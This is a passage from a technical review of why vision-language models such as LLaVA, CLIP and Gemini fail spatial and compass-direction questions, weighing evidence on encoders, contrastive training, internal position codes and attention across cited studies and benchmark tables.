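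Measuring one-sidedness would then require counting how many of those examples put north somewhere other than the top. Outsiders could do this for open collections, but not for GPT-4o or Gemini, whose developers don't publish their training data. Until someone counts them, it is reasonable to assume that compass examples are rare and mostly have north at the top, but this assumption rests on how people usually draw maps. Tests that rotate the axes in a picture can show whether models favor north at the top, but not that the training data caused it.

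## The view that the image encoder loses direction

On this view, direction is already weak or missing in the image encoder's output. The language model could not recover it by reasoning, because it never receives the pixels. Better captions would also do little good if the training method did not require the encoder to use them.

Loss of direction in the encoder could explain only part of the difficulty of compass questions. In LLaVA and similar models, the encoder processes the picture without the question, so the language model receives the same visual tokens whether the question asks for "lower left" or "southwest". The loss would therefore cause errors in both versions. It could explain why Gemini misread the direction of more than a third of the single icons in the compass benchmark. But if Gemini also encodes pictures separately, the loss can't explain why its score on letters fell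 by more than half when the questions switched to compass terms.

### What contrastive training rewards

The argument about contrastive training that Kamath and colleagues apply to spatial phrases goes back to *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). The objects alone usually identify the right caption, so a model matching a picture of a horse eating grass gains almost nothing from knowing which is eating which, or which is on the left.

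The formula for CLIP's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, shows how weak the incentive is. For picture *i*, the part of the loss that matches pictures to captions is

−log( exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>) ),

where *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the scaled similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*. The loss approaches zero as the true caption's score pulls ahead of the rest. Now suppose the batch also contains the true caption with its two objects swapped. A model that ignores word order gives both captions the same score, so the fraction can't exceed one half and the loss can't fall below log 2, about 0.69. If, say, one picture in 1,000 had such a rival, ignoring order would cost an average of only 0.0007 per picture.

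Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how well models match pictures and captions after either shuffling the words of every caption or cutting every picture into nine tiles and shuffling the tiles. The table shows how often, in percent, models ranked a correct caption first. BLIP is another model trained on pictures and captions, and Flickr30k is a collection of captioned photographs.

| | CLIP, COCO | BLIP, COCO | CLIP, Flickr30k | BLIP, Flickr30k |
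|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 50.3 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 97.2 |
| Shuffled words | 34.1 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 90.2 |
| Shuffled tiles | 28.4 | 59.4 | 55.9 | 87.5 |

They describe most of the losses as marginal, which understates them. On COCO, CLIP lost about a third of its correct matches when the words were shuffled and more than two-fifths when the image tiles were shuffled. But it still found a correct caption for more than a quarter of the pictures without their original arrangement, in a test with 5,000 pictures where guessing would almost never succeed.

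The researchers then tried to remove the shortcut. They retrained CLIP on COCO, adding false captions made by swapping words or phrases, as well as pictures that closely resembled one another. They tested the new model, NegCLIP, on pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". It chose the true caption 81% of the time, compared with 59% for the original CLIP. Both figures are averages that give 48 relations equal weight, and the results for individual relations vary widely. The table shows some of them in percent.

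| Relation | Test cases | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 86 |
| under | 132 | 64 | 43 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 75 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 29 |
| wearing | 949 | 47 | 99 |

Left and right make up nearly two-thirds of the test cases, and NegCLIP did no better than chance on them. It improved on "on" and "in front of" but got worse on "under" and "behind". A model would show this pattern if it had learned which object people usually mention first. Given a photo of a cup on a table, it would correctly prefer "the cup is on the table" to "the table is on the cup", but it would also prefer "the cup is under the table" to "the table is under the cup".

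*Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models can pick the true caption from its wording alone. On one test of swapped roles, NegCLIP still chose the true caption 62.8% of the time when the captions were paired with unrelated pictures. On left and right, where both orders are equally plausible, CLIP, NegCLIP and SigLIP 2 all scored within half a percentage point of 50%, even with the correct pictures.

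Contrastive training may still be able to teach direction. Yamamoto and colleagues' miniature models learned left and right with the same objective when every two-object caption stated the relation. NegCLIP's false captions came from COCO captions, few of which mention left or right, so the model rarely had to tell them apart in training.

### Is the image encoder at fault?

A poor matching score alone doesn't show that the image encoder is at fault, because the score also depends on the text encoder. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) finds that CLIP's text encoder preserves 98% of the signal in a caption's words for color but only 52% for spatial relations, and that a wider text encoder did not help. LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so this loss can't affect its answers.

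Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence of that kind in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, encodes quite differently. From 150 of these pairs they wrote 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, to make the MMVP benchmark. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Most of the vision-language models scored below that, although GPT-4V and Gemini scored above it.

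The researchers also sorted the difficulties into nine types and tested ten CLIP-type models on 15 pairs of each. The models correctly matched between zero and four of the 15 "orientation and direction" pairs, about as well as guessing or worse. The smallest model and one with five billion parameters each got two pairs right, so size did not solve the problem.

Tong and colleagues found that the question types that were hard for CLIP were also hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder, with a correlation above 0.7 for each model. They conclude that the encoder's weaknesses carry over to the larger model. That is plausible, but with only nine question types, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Gaps in training data could produce the same correlation if both the captions and LLaVA's training conversations rarely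 described orientation. The researchers also chose the original image pairs because CLIP confuses them, so low scores on similar pairs are partly a result of that selection.

Two newer comparisons give mixed support to the idea that contrastive training is to blame:

- *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how accurately internal features line up with the right part of a picture. With the same language model, the score was 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA (another encoder trained without text) and 0.201 for CLIP. The study blames CLIP's objective for discarding spatial detail, but location is a different property from direction, and CLIP's score rose with larger language models.
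- *Same Space or Not* (2026) asks which of four views of a scene contradicts the others. The encoders "answered" by picking the view least similar to the rest. When the odd view had objects swapped, CLIP encoders found it only 5% to 10% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Ordinary vision transformers did no better, so this failure is not specific to CLIP. The rule compares overall appearance, which a swap barely changes, so it may miss direction that an encoder does record.

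Testing this view directly means looking for direction in the encoder's output. Li and colleagues report that they could recover it there, as do Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*.

### Replacing the encoder

If the encoder is the problem, a better one should help. Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's output with CLIP's inside LLaVA in different proportions. Increasing DINOv2's share improved answers to their visual questions until that share passed 75%, but it also made the model worse at following instructions, with a sharp decline at 87.5%. Interleaving the two sets of visual tokens instead of adding them improved the visual answers without making the model worse at following instructions. So DINOv2 supplied something useful that CLIP either lacked or represented in a less accessible form.

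In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with each of three others and trained the resulting models on LLaVA's usual data. SigLIP is a contrastive encoder like CLIP. SigLIP 2 adds other training goals, including filling in hidden parts of an image. AIMv2 learns to generate both image patches and text, so its training rewards detail in every patch.

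They also tested two-dimensional position codes, which encode a patch's row and column separately. Language models usually mark a token's place with a single number, its position in the sequence.

*Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (March 2026) republishes the January paper's main experiment. The two papers have the same ten authors and identical tables of spatial results, so they count as one study. The January paper emphasizes that these design choices can improve spatial reasoning on several benchmarks, while the March paper concludes more cautiously that the choices shape spatial behavior but do not fully resolve the problem.

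The table shows accuracy in percent. In each cell, the first number is without two-dimensional codes and the second is with them. The first number under CLIP is for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5.

| Benchmark | What it tests | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | details that CLIP tends to miss | 57.7 / 51.3 | 43.3 / 50.7 | 42.7 / 48.0 | 51.3 / 56.0 |
| CV-Bench 2D | positions and counting | 49.0 / 44.3 | 41.2 / 42.5 | 44.2 / 41.5 | 46.6 / 43.2 |
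| VSR | 66 spatial relations | 55.8 / 57.2 | 54.9 / 57.7 | 52.7 / 56.5 | 56.2 / 60.3 |
| TopViewRS | maps seen from above | 38.4 / 28.3 | 34.9 / 29.5 | 37.1 / 33.0 | 33.9 / 33.8 |
| GQA | objects, properties and relations | 33.2 / 34.4 | 25.6 / 38.4 | 24.0 / 34.6 | 32.5 / 32.3 |
| TallyQA | counting | 70.7 / 65.4 | 67.2 / 61.6 | 68.4 / 64.6 | 71.0 / 69.0 |
| CountBenchQA | counting | 46.8 / 29.0 | 58.1 / 48.3 | 53.2 / 40.2 | 73.9 / 71.9 |

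The largest gain over the unmodified model was in counting, where AIMv2 raised the CountBenchQA score from 46.8% to 73.9%. The best gains elsewhere were 5.2 points on GQA, 4.5 on VSR and 0.3 on TallyQA. On MMVP, CV-Bench 2D and TopViewRS, no variant beat the unmodified model. The March paper reports that AIMv2 had the best LLaVA score on CV-Bench 2D, but the unmodified model scored 2.4 points higher. The MMVP result is especially hard to reconcile with the encoder view. Tong and colleagues built that benchmark from pictures that CLIP confuses, so a different encoder should have helped most there.

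The two-dimensional codes raised the score in only 11 of the 28 comparisons, but they raised it for all four encoders on VSR, the benchmark most concerned with spatial relations, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. It is unclear what this implies about the encoder, because the January paper's conclusion places the codes inside the image encoder, while the March paper places them where the model combines image and text.

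The comparison is also in doubt because the unmodified model scored only 33.2% on GQA, while another team's reproduction of LLaVA-1.5 (described below) scored 61.5%. Something in the training or scoring evidently lowered the result, so differences of a few points between variants may not be reliable. Alam and colleagues reduced the images to 256 by 256 pixels, which may have contributed. They leave for later work a separate test of image size, a version with DINOv2, and a check of what spatial information each encoder contains.

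### Large image tokens and weak position signals

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, place the main problem slightly later, where the visual tokens enter the language model. In their account, the encoder's output may still contain useful detail, but the tokens are so large in magnitude that they drown out the signal for their order. The argument has five steps:

1. The language model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key, and compares one token's query with another's key to decide how much attention to pay. Its position codes rotate both lists by an angle that depends on the token's place. Rotation leaves their lengths unchanged.
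2. The score between a text token's query *q* and an image token's key *k* is *s* = |*q*| |*k*| cos φ / √*d*, where φ is the angle that carries the position signal and *d* is the number of entries in each list. Longer lists give larger scores.
3. Qi and colleagues measured the tokens for 5,000 COCO pictures and their captions. The lengths of the image tokens ranged from about 10 to 1,000, and those of the text tokens from about 0.3 to 1.
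4. If queries and keys grow in proportion, image tokens would overwhelm the text. The model therefore learns to scale their scores down in order to write coherent sentences, which leaves each image token with a small attention weight α.
5. The effect of position on that weight is ∂α/∂φ = α (∂*s*/∂φ − Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> ∂*s*<sub>k</sub>/∂φ), where the sum runs over all the tokens. Since α multiplies the whole expression, a small weight means that position has little influence.

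The derivation's weakest assumption is that queries and keys grow with the tokens. LLaVA's language model rescales each token just before computing its query and key, which removes most of the difference in magnitude between tokens. Large tokens could still cause trouble, but through a different mechanism from the one in the derivation. Each layer adds its results to the token, and a small addition barely changes a token with very large values.

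Qi and colleagues' shuffling test supports the broader claim that the language model makes little use of token order. When they randomly reordered LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens before passing them to the language model, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on POPE (object presence), 0.33 on CV-Bench 2D, 0.85 on VQAv2 (general question answering), and 2.74 on GQA.

The shuffling test has two limits. The image encoder already adds position information to each token, so shuffling the tokens removes only one of the model's clues to position. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, removing the ordering information inside the visual tokens significantly lowered spatial performance, which suggests that models rely on position information from the encoder. The benchmarks may also require little spatial information. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with all 576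 tokens averaged into one, accuracy fell by at most 8.5 points, and they acknowledge that the benchmarks may be partly responsible for the small drop.

They therefore built a synthetic benchmark of 500 pictures of colored shapes with 3,000 questions, such as whether the circle is below the square, and retrained LLaVA-1.5 in two ways. One version normalizes the image tokens, shrinking their vectors to about the length of text token vectors. The other also uses output from layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the image encoder, because earlier layers may retain more local detail. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its first two rows average three published categories each.

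| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Normalized | Normalized, with earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: where an object is in the picture | 76.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Synthetic: where one object is from another | 36.9 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Synthetic: all questions | 56.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| GQA | 61.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |

Normalization alone added 2.7 points on the synthetic benchmark and 3.3 on CV-Bench 2D. These gains are too small for token size to be the main reason for the errors. On questions about two objects, normalization added only about two points, and the normalized model still got most of those questions wrong.

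The earlier layers added another 5.5 points on the synthetic benchmark, and about seven on questions about two objects. The results do not include a version with earlier layers but no normalization, so the separate effect of the earlier layers is uncertain. But the extra information came from the same CLIP encoder, which favors a narrower version of the encoder view, in which the middle layers contain spatial detail that becomes weaker, or harder for the language model to use, by the final layer.

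## Is the direction present inside the model but unused?

Another explanation is that the direction survives in the encoder's output, and perhaps deep into the language model, but the model does not use it when answering. A better readout might then be enough to fix the problem, whereas a model whose encoder loses the direction needs a better encoder.

To show that the direction is present but unused, researchers need to find the correct direction in the model's internal states on questions the model gets wrong. Finding it on questions the model answers correctly shows only how the model gets those questions right.

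### Why some scores cannot tell left from right

Li and colleagues examined how encoders such as CLIP match captions to pictures. They attribute part of the failure on left and right to the arithmetic of the scoring rule, a problem they call readout blindness.

Suppose a picture shows a cup on the left and a plate on the right. A simple rule scores a caption by comparing every word with every patch of the picture and adding up each word's best match. If "cup" contributes 0.30, "plate" 0.25 and "left" 0.05, the caption "the cup is left of the plate" scores 0.60. The caption "the plate is left of the cup" has the same words, so it also scores 0.60. Further training might raise the match for "cup" to 0.50, but both captions would then score 0.80.

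Adding information about the layout does not help if swapping the two objects leaves the rule's result unchanged. Suppose the cup's center is 0.2 of the way across the picture and the plate's center is 0.8. The distance between them is 0.6 in either direction, so a rule that uses distance still gives both captions the same score. Li and colleagues prove that this happens with any symmetric comparison of regions, meaning *f*(A, B) = *f*(B, A), if the rule encodes each word separately. Subtraction breaks the tie because it is not symmetric: 0.2 − 0.8 is −0.6, while 0.8 − 0.2 is +0.6.

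The proof does not cover the score that CLIP normally uses. CLIP's text encoder reads the whole caption in order, so "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup" produce different lists of numbers. Li and colleagues checked 3,918 left-right pairs from the test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues and found no two captions with identical lists and no tied scores. CLIP still did no better than guessing, so its failure was measured in testing rather than mathematically necessary. The check does not show whether the direction is lost when the image encoder condenses the patches into one list, or remains in that list in a form that the caption's list does not match.

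### Comparing the centers of the two objects

Li and colleagues built a readout around the subtraction. It uses the encoder as it is, with no further training:

1. It compares each content word in the caption with each patch of the picture.
2. It divides each patch's fixed weight among the words according to how well they match, and keeps only the weight above an even split.
3. For each of the two nouns, it averages the positions of the patches by weight, which gives a center for each object.
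4. It subtracts one center from the other along the axis that the caption names.

The score is *D* = **e** · (**c**<sub>s</sub> − **c**<sub>o</sub>), where **c**<sub>s</sub> and **c**<sub>o</sub> are the centers of the caption's subject and object and **e** is an arrow of length 1 in the stated direction. For "the cup is left of the plate", **e** points left and *D* is +0.6. For the reversed caption, *D* is −0.6, so the true caption scores higher.

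Li and colleagues again used unrelated pictures to check how much the wording alone reveals the answer. On a test of who does what to whom, LLaVA-1.5 chose the true caption 93.3% of the time with the right pictures and 88.5% with unrelated ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on five tests where the wording offers little help.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP's usual score | CLIP, comparing centers | Same, unrelated pictures | SigLIP 2, comparing centers |
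|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right pairs | 50 | 49.6 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 92.1 |
| COCO photographs, two objects | 50 | 45.3 | 92.3 | 51.7 | 96.5 |
| Matched photographs, tabletop | 50 | 53.7 | 93.2 | 52.3 | 100 |
| VSR, horizontal relations | 50 | 53.9 | 73.9 | 47.8 | 76.1 |
| Matched photographs, furniture | 25 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 74.3 |

Comparing centers failed most clearly on the furniture photographs, where it barely helped CLIP, apparently because CLIP often located one of the objects badly. In a separate check of all 412 photographs, the estimated centers contradicted the true relation 147 times with CLIP and 36 times with SigLIP 2. A variant that locates each word independently, so that a large table cannot take weight from a small cup, raised CLIP to 41.2%.

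Some of the VSR errors come from the reference frame, because the method subtracts positions in the image and so can only answer in the camera frame. When annotators had judged a true statement from the viewer's position, the method's answer matched theirs 92.9% of the time. For the 67 true statements they had judged from the object's own perspective, it matched only 22.4% of the time.

The results show that CLIP keeps the information needed to tell left from right, which is a narrower claim than that its features "retain" direction. The readout already has each patch's position in the grid, so the encoder only has to indicate which patches look like a cup and which look like a plate. The subtraction then gives the direction. The results don't show whether CLIP keeps the direction of a single arrow, because that direction is not a difference between two named objects.

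LLaVA receives the patches rather than CLIP's matching score, so readout blindness in the strict sense cannot explain its errors. It still left information in the patches unused. On the left-right pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 15.6 points from seeing the right picture instead of an unrelated one. Comparing centers with CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, gained 40.6 points. The newer Qwen3.6-27B gained 40.7 points when it answered in chat, and it got 99.4% of the furniture photographs right. The gap between the information in the patches and the models' answers was therefore wide in 2023 and has nearly closed for simple positions.

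### Position codes inside the language model

A better external readout shows that the information was available, but not whether the language model uses it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for this information inside 11 models. They found that the models attach a position code to the word for an object. When a question mentions a cup, part of the internal state at the word "cup" depends on where the cup is in the picture.

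To isolate that component, the researchers placed pictures of objects at each position in a four-by-four grid, over random backgrounds. They recorded the state at the object's word and subtracted the object's average over all 16 positions, which removes what is specific to cups or dogs. Averaging over many objects leaves the code for the position:

code(*i*, *j*) = average over objects of [state with the object at (*i*, *j*) − that object's average state].

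The resulting codes form an approximate grid. The model's internal state for the word "left" lies closer to the codes for positions on the left.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether the codes affect answers. They took photographs with a known relation, such as a bottle to the left of a plant, and added codes for the opposite arrangement to the words for the two objects. In the median model, this reversed the preferred answer in about 64% of cases. Random changes of the same size reversed it in 29.5%, so even random changes this large alter many answers, but the codes had a much larger effect.

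They also swapped the model's internal states for a photograph with those for its mirror image. Swapping the picture tokens changed the answer only in early layers, while swapping the text tokens had a growing effect in later layers. Swapping only the object words had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that information about position passes from the picture to the object words partway through the model.

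Kang and colleagues found a different problem in two weaker models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B. On the photographs these models got wrong, their position codes tended to be wrong too, and their later layers had followed those codes faithfully. Blurring parts of the pictures suggested that LLaVA's errors began with poor detection of objects in the encoder, while Llama's arose later, as position passed from the picture to the words. Kang and colleagues call these diagnoses preliminary. Still, finding a position code in a model doesn't show that the model failed to use it. LLaVA's answers used its code, so "present but unused" is the wrong description of those errors.

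*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* finds that information about the layout of objects comes mainly from the image encoder. The language model plays a secondary role by adding information about the objects' order to the visual tokens that cover them. The study trained simple classifiers on 90 pictures to read the order of three objects from the visual tokens as they enter the language model. The classifiers were almost perfect on 30 other pictures. They also worked on background patches, where the predicted positions formed strips in line with the objects, so the encoder had apparently spread information about the layout across the whole picture.

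The same study then amplified this signal in every visual token while five models answered questions about complicated COCO photographs. This corrected up to 55% of their wrong answers. This result is the best evidence for unused direction in natural pictures, because the procedure strengthened what the encoder had already supplied. Even in the best case, though, a large share of the errors remains unexplained.

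An answer about two objects also depends on which is the target and which is the reference. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tested this by swapping either the objects in the picture or their names in the question. Either change should reverse the answer. On matched photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral got 88.9% of the original questions right, but it got both the original and the name-swapped version right in only 81.0% of cases, and both the original and the object-swapped version right in 78.3%.

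Researchers traced information about the objects' positions from the picture tokens in early layers, through the object names in the question, to the last token before the answer. Replacing the states of all the picture tokens reversed LLaVA's answer in 62.9% of cases, averaged over layers, while replacing only the tokens for the objects and the rows or columns around them did so in 34.0%. This fits the finding that information about the layout is spread over the whole picture.

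Song and colleagues also found a separate component that marks an object as target or reference, which they estimated on synthetic scenes. Strengthening it while models answered questions about photographs improved accuracy and consistency in most settings, without retraining. Some of the models' errors therefore came from marking the roles too weakly, even though the positions were available. Compass questions with a pointer depend on the same distinction, because swapping *t* and *r* changes the result of *t* − *r* + *c*.

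### When a shifted code changes the answer

In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) assumed that position codes exist and asked when they affect the answer. They tested ten open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on photographs from RefCOCO, a collection in which phrases identify particular objects. The models had to classify an object's position as top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right.

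For each layer, the researchers averaged the internal states at the object's word over the pictures in each quadrant, which gave four averages, *C*<sub>q</sub>. To push an object toward another quadrant they changed the state *h* at its word:

*h* ← *h* + α (*C*<sub>target</sub> − *C*<sub>source</sub>), with α = 5.

If the object is at the top left and the target is the bottom right, the formula subtracts the top-left average from the bottom-right average and multiplies the difference by five. The researchers computed the averages from pictures other than the one under test. They then counted how often the model's answer changed to the target's letter, and subtracted the rate for a random change of the same size. An effect of 20 points means the shift moved 20 more answers in 100 to the target than the random change did.

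In RefCOCO, shifts in the earliest layers had almost no effect, although the position code was already present. The effect peaked between layers 8 and 16 in the smaller models and between layers 20 and 32 in most of the larger ones. Wang and Xu conclude that a model can represent a position many layers before the position influences the answer. The boundary was less sharp in GQA, a second set of photographs. All four models with layer-by-layer results had effects of about 8 points by layer 4, and the effect peaked at layer 8 of 28 in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. By layer 20, the effect at the object's word had nearly vanished in all four.

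The prompt had a larger influence. The table shows the effect in percentage points for half of the models under three instructions. Each row uses the layer where the "describe" instruction had the largest effect.

| Model | Answer with the letter only | "Let's think step by step" | Describe where the object is, then give the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.9 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.8 | 0 | 10.3 |
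| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 6.9 | 0 | 40.3 |

Under the step-by-step instruction, the effect at the object's word was at most 0.6 points in eight of the ten models, whichever layer the researchers shifted. Instructing the models to describe what is in the picture restored the effect in all eight. Wang and Xu interpret this as a gate that closes when a model reasons abstractly in words and stays open when it attends to the picture.

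That interpretation is doubtful because the researchers measured each model's preference among the four letters immediately after the prompt, and a model told to think step by step does not write its answer there. They also checked three models at the point where each wrote its answer. There, the shift at layer 16 moved LLaVA-OneVision's answers by 12.5 points, close to its effect under the letter-only prompt, but moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by only 1.1 points and InternVL3-8B's by −0.5. In the earlier measurement, the shift had seemed to affect Qwen's answers but not LLaVA-OneVision's.

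The "describe" instruction also ends by asking for only the letter, while the step-by-step instruction does not mention a letter, and this difference may explain some of the contrast. Step-by-step prompts removed the effect for questions about color too, in all ten models, so the suppression is not specific to direction.

The position may still influence the answer even when the shift has a small effect at the object's word. When Wang and Xu applied the same shift at the last token of the prompt, it worked in deeper layers of several models. In InternVL3-8B, the effect on GQA reached 45.5 points at layer 20, compared with 11.2 points at the object's word in layer 12.

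In a final experiment, the models could write up to 128 tokens while the objects were shifted toward wrong quadrants. With the letter-only prompt, accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points in nine of the ten models (from 74.2% to 53.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example), so these models do use the position codes.

Janus-Pro-7B was the exception. Under the "describe" prompt, the shift had its largest effect on the letters, 40.3 points, yet accuracy with full answers rose slightly, from 57.5% to 60.3%. With the letter-only prompt, accuracy stayed at 50.0%. Wang and Xu suspect that Janus, which can also generate images, writes its answers by a route that their method does not reach. The letter-only result may have a simpler cause, because the accuracy test shifted Janus at layer 16, whereas the letter-only effect peaked at layer 12 and on GQA had fallen to 0.2 points by layer 16. Either way, changing a model's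 immediate preference among letters does not always change its final answer.

The experiment shows that position codes can influence answers, and that their influence varies with the layer and the place in the prompt. It does not test whether the codes were right when the models were wrong, so it cannot by itself show that the errors happen because models fail to use direction information they contain.

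### Where the model attends

Another version of this explanation is that the problem lies in the language model's attention. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, found that image tokens made up about 90% of LLaVA-1.5's input but received about 10% of its attention when it began to answer. Increasing attention evenly across the whole image did not improve accuracy, so the amount of attention was not the main problem.

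Where the model attended mattered more. The researchers used an object detector to mark the two objects in each furniture photograph and measured how well the model's attention overlapped with them. In layer 17, a randomly chosen correct answer had greater overlap than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 95% of the time. When the model was wrong, it had often attended too little to the right object or too much to something irrelevant.

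Their remedy, AdaptVis, changes how concentrated the attention is by multiplying the raw attention scores of the picture tokens by a number α before the model turns them into weights. If there were only two patches, with raw scores of 2 and 1, their weights would be 73% and 27%. With α = 0.5 they would become 62% and 38%, and with α = 2 they would become 88% and 12%. AdaptVis flattens the attention when the model is unsure of its answer and sharpens it when the model is confident. The table shows accuracy in percent.

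| Photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | with AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | with AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, furniture | 60.3 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 98.2 |
| Matched, tabletop | 73.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 |

AdaptVis adds nothing to the picture or to the model's knowledge, so when it corrects a wrong answer, the information must already have been available to the language model, as the unused-direction account predicts. However, the gains are much smaller on ordinary COCO photographs, and they depend on tuning. Chen and colleagues chose α and the confidence threshold on a validation set and note that the best values vary with the pictures and the prompt.

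The largest gain is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. The researchers report that LLaVA-1.6 with AdaptVis got all four pictures right in 57.0% of the sets of furniture photographs. If it was right on 98.2% of the pictures, at most 7.2% of complete sets could contain an error, so at least 92.8% should have been fully correct. The two figures can't describe the same complete sets, so the 50-point gain calls for some caution until someone explains the difference.

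Two other studies support the general picture but give less detail about direction. *Attention in Space* (2026) finds that few attention heads specialize in spatial tasks. Activating dormant ones improved spatial answers without retraining, and removing the active ones made the answers worse. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more broadly that vision-language models hold reliable visual evidence internally but underuse it.

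### A person's facing

All of these experiments concern where objects are. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, studied which way a person faces, which is closer to the compass benchmark's questions about pointers. They showed LLaVA-1.5-13B a figure at various angles to the camera and asked about directions from the figure's point of view. The model got every question right when the figure's view roughly matched the camera's and every question wrong when the views were roughly opposite. Guessing would have produced some right answers in the second group, so LLaVA evidently located the objects and then answered from the camera's point of view each time.

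The unmodified model still contained information about which way the figure faced. Leonard and Murray found units, single numbers in the model's internal states, whose values depended on whether the figure's view matched the camera's. These values changed smoothly with the angle instead of switching between two levels. Such units appeared both in the language model and in the layer that connects the encoder to it, so the encoder had preserved some information about the figure's direction.

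The researchers then retrained the model to write special tokens describing orientation before it answers. One version used the positions of the shoulders and hips and the angle of the body. Another used boxes around the objects and the angle each one faces. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions where the figure's view opposes the camera's, averaged over prompts with and without written reasoning.

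| Model | Accuracy, opposed views |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0 |
| Trained with body information in ordinary words | 85 |
| Trained with body tokens | 95 or 100, depending on the source of the body positions |
| Trained with object-angle tokens | 80 |

The test used few questions. Scores before averaging move in steps of ten points, which suggests ten questions per group. Training with ordinary words already removed most of the error. On 3DSRBench, the model trained with words scored 63%, compared with 54% for the one trained with body tokens and 40% for the base model.

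Leonard and Murray conclude that the original model had the signals for facing but did not represent them in a format it could transform. The units make this plausible, but they do not show how accurate the signal was before training. A unit can vary with facing and still be too noisy to distinguish one eighth-turn from the next, so some of the improvement may come from a sharper signal rather than better use of the old one.

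### The missing compass experiments

Almost all the experiments on internal states test for left, right, above, below or a quadrant. They seldom require a model to relabel the picture, so they test whether *t* is available and, in Leonard and Murray's case, whether something like *r* is. They don't test *c*, the compass label, or the sum that combines it with *t* and *r*.

The compass benchmark gives indirect evidence about that last step, since Gemini 1.5 could often place one letter relative to another in image terms but seldom in compass terms. Scores alone don't show whether the model finds *t* but adds *c* incorrectly, or never looks up *t* when the question mentions a compass.

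A small change to Wang and Xu's method could separate these cases. Suppose the question defines the top of the picture as west, and the letter Q lies to the lower left of P, so the right answer is southeast. The experimenter shifts the model's internal code for Q's position from the lower left to the upper left. If the model uses both the position and the stated frame, its answer should change from southeast to southwest. If it uses the position but assumes that north is at the top, its answer should change from southwest to northwest. If the position is present but unused, the shift should change the answer no more than random noise does.

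## Do models miss the stated reference direction or override it?

A model that reads the picture correctly can still get a compass question wrong if it misses or overrides the line saying where north is. A model that misses the line answers as if it weren't there, while one that overrides it registers the line but still answers as if north were at the top. Sidhu and Hockenmaier saw overriding in their text-only grids, where models sometimes repeated the stated axis correctly and then placed a block as if the axis pointed the usual way. A one-letter reply doesn't show which of the two happened, so the evidence has to come from patterns in the scores.

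### What an always-north model would score

This report's own argument starts from the always-north shortcut, in which a model answers *t* instead of *t* − *r* + *c*. The offset, *c* − *r*, is the number of places by which the question turns the compass away from its usual position. If the offsets are evenly spread, a model using the shortcut scores 12.5%, the same as guessing, even if it sees perfectly.

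Perception errors don't change this result. Suppose the model misreads the target by *e* places and answers *t* + *e*. It is right only when *e* equals the offset, which again happens one time in eight if the offset is evenly spread and unrelated to the error. A model that ignores the frame therefore scores 12.5% however well it perceives the target. This means a compass score near chance cannot distinguish a model that can't perceive direction from one that always ignores the stated frame.

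A score far below chance can show that a model is following a habit, because guessing doesn't produce such a score. Leaving out the questions with an offset of zero is one way to get scores that low. The table shows the percentage each of four habits would score on questions that define "up" as a compass direction, with targets spread evenly around the picture.

| Habit | "Up" can be any of the eight directions | "Up" is north, east, south or west | "Up" is always south |
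|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
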